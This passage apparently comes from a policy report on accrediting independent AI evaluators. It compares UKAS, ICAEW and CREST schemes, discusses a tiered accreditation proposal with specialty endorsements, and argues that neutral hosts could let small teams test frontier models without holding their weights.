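Other schemes sound similar but cover something else. UKAS (2025), Britain's accreditation body, described a programme for organizations that certify how companies manage AI, which is different from attacking a model. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* describes a government option to have UKAS accredit assurance firms more broadly, but says there are too few technical standards to judge them by. In July 2026, CREST, a cybersecurity industry body, introduced AI requirements for penetration testers who use AI, not for people who test it. But CREST can enforce these requirements through its existing complaints and discipline process, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. A scheme for AI evaluators would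 need a similar process, so that an evaluator who leaked a model or hid failed runs could lose accreditation.

Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered scheme with endorsements for particular specialties. A five-person team could then qualify to test for biological risks without proving that it could audit a whole company. They would also give legal protection only to auditors who follow good practice, which would give evaluators a reason to keep the records a developer needs.

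Accrediting evaluators matters less when a neutral host runs the model, because the evaluator never holds the weights. A small team with good questions but no security department could then test a frontier model safely. The host would need the strictest checks, since it would hold both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. Neither California's rules nor Singapore's were written for checking such hosts.
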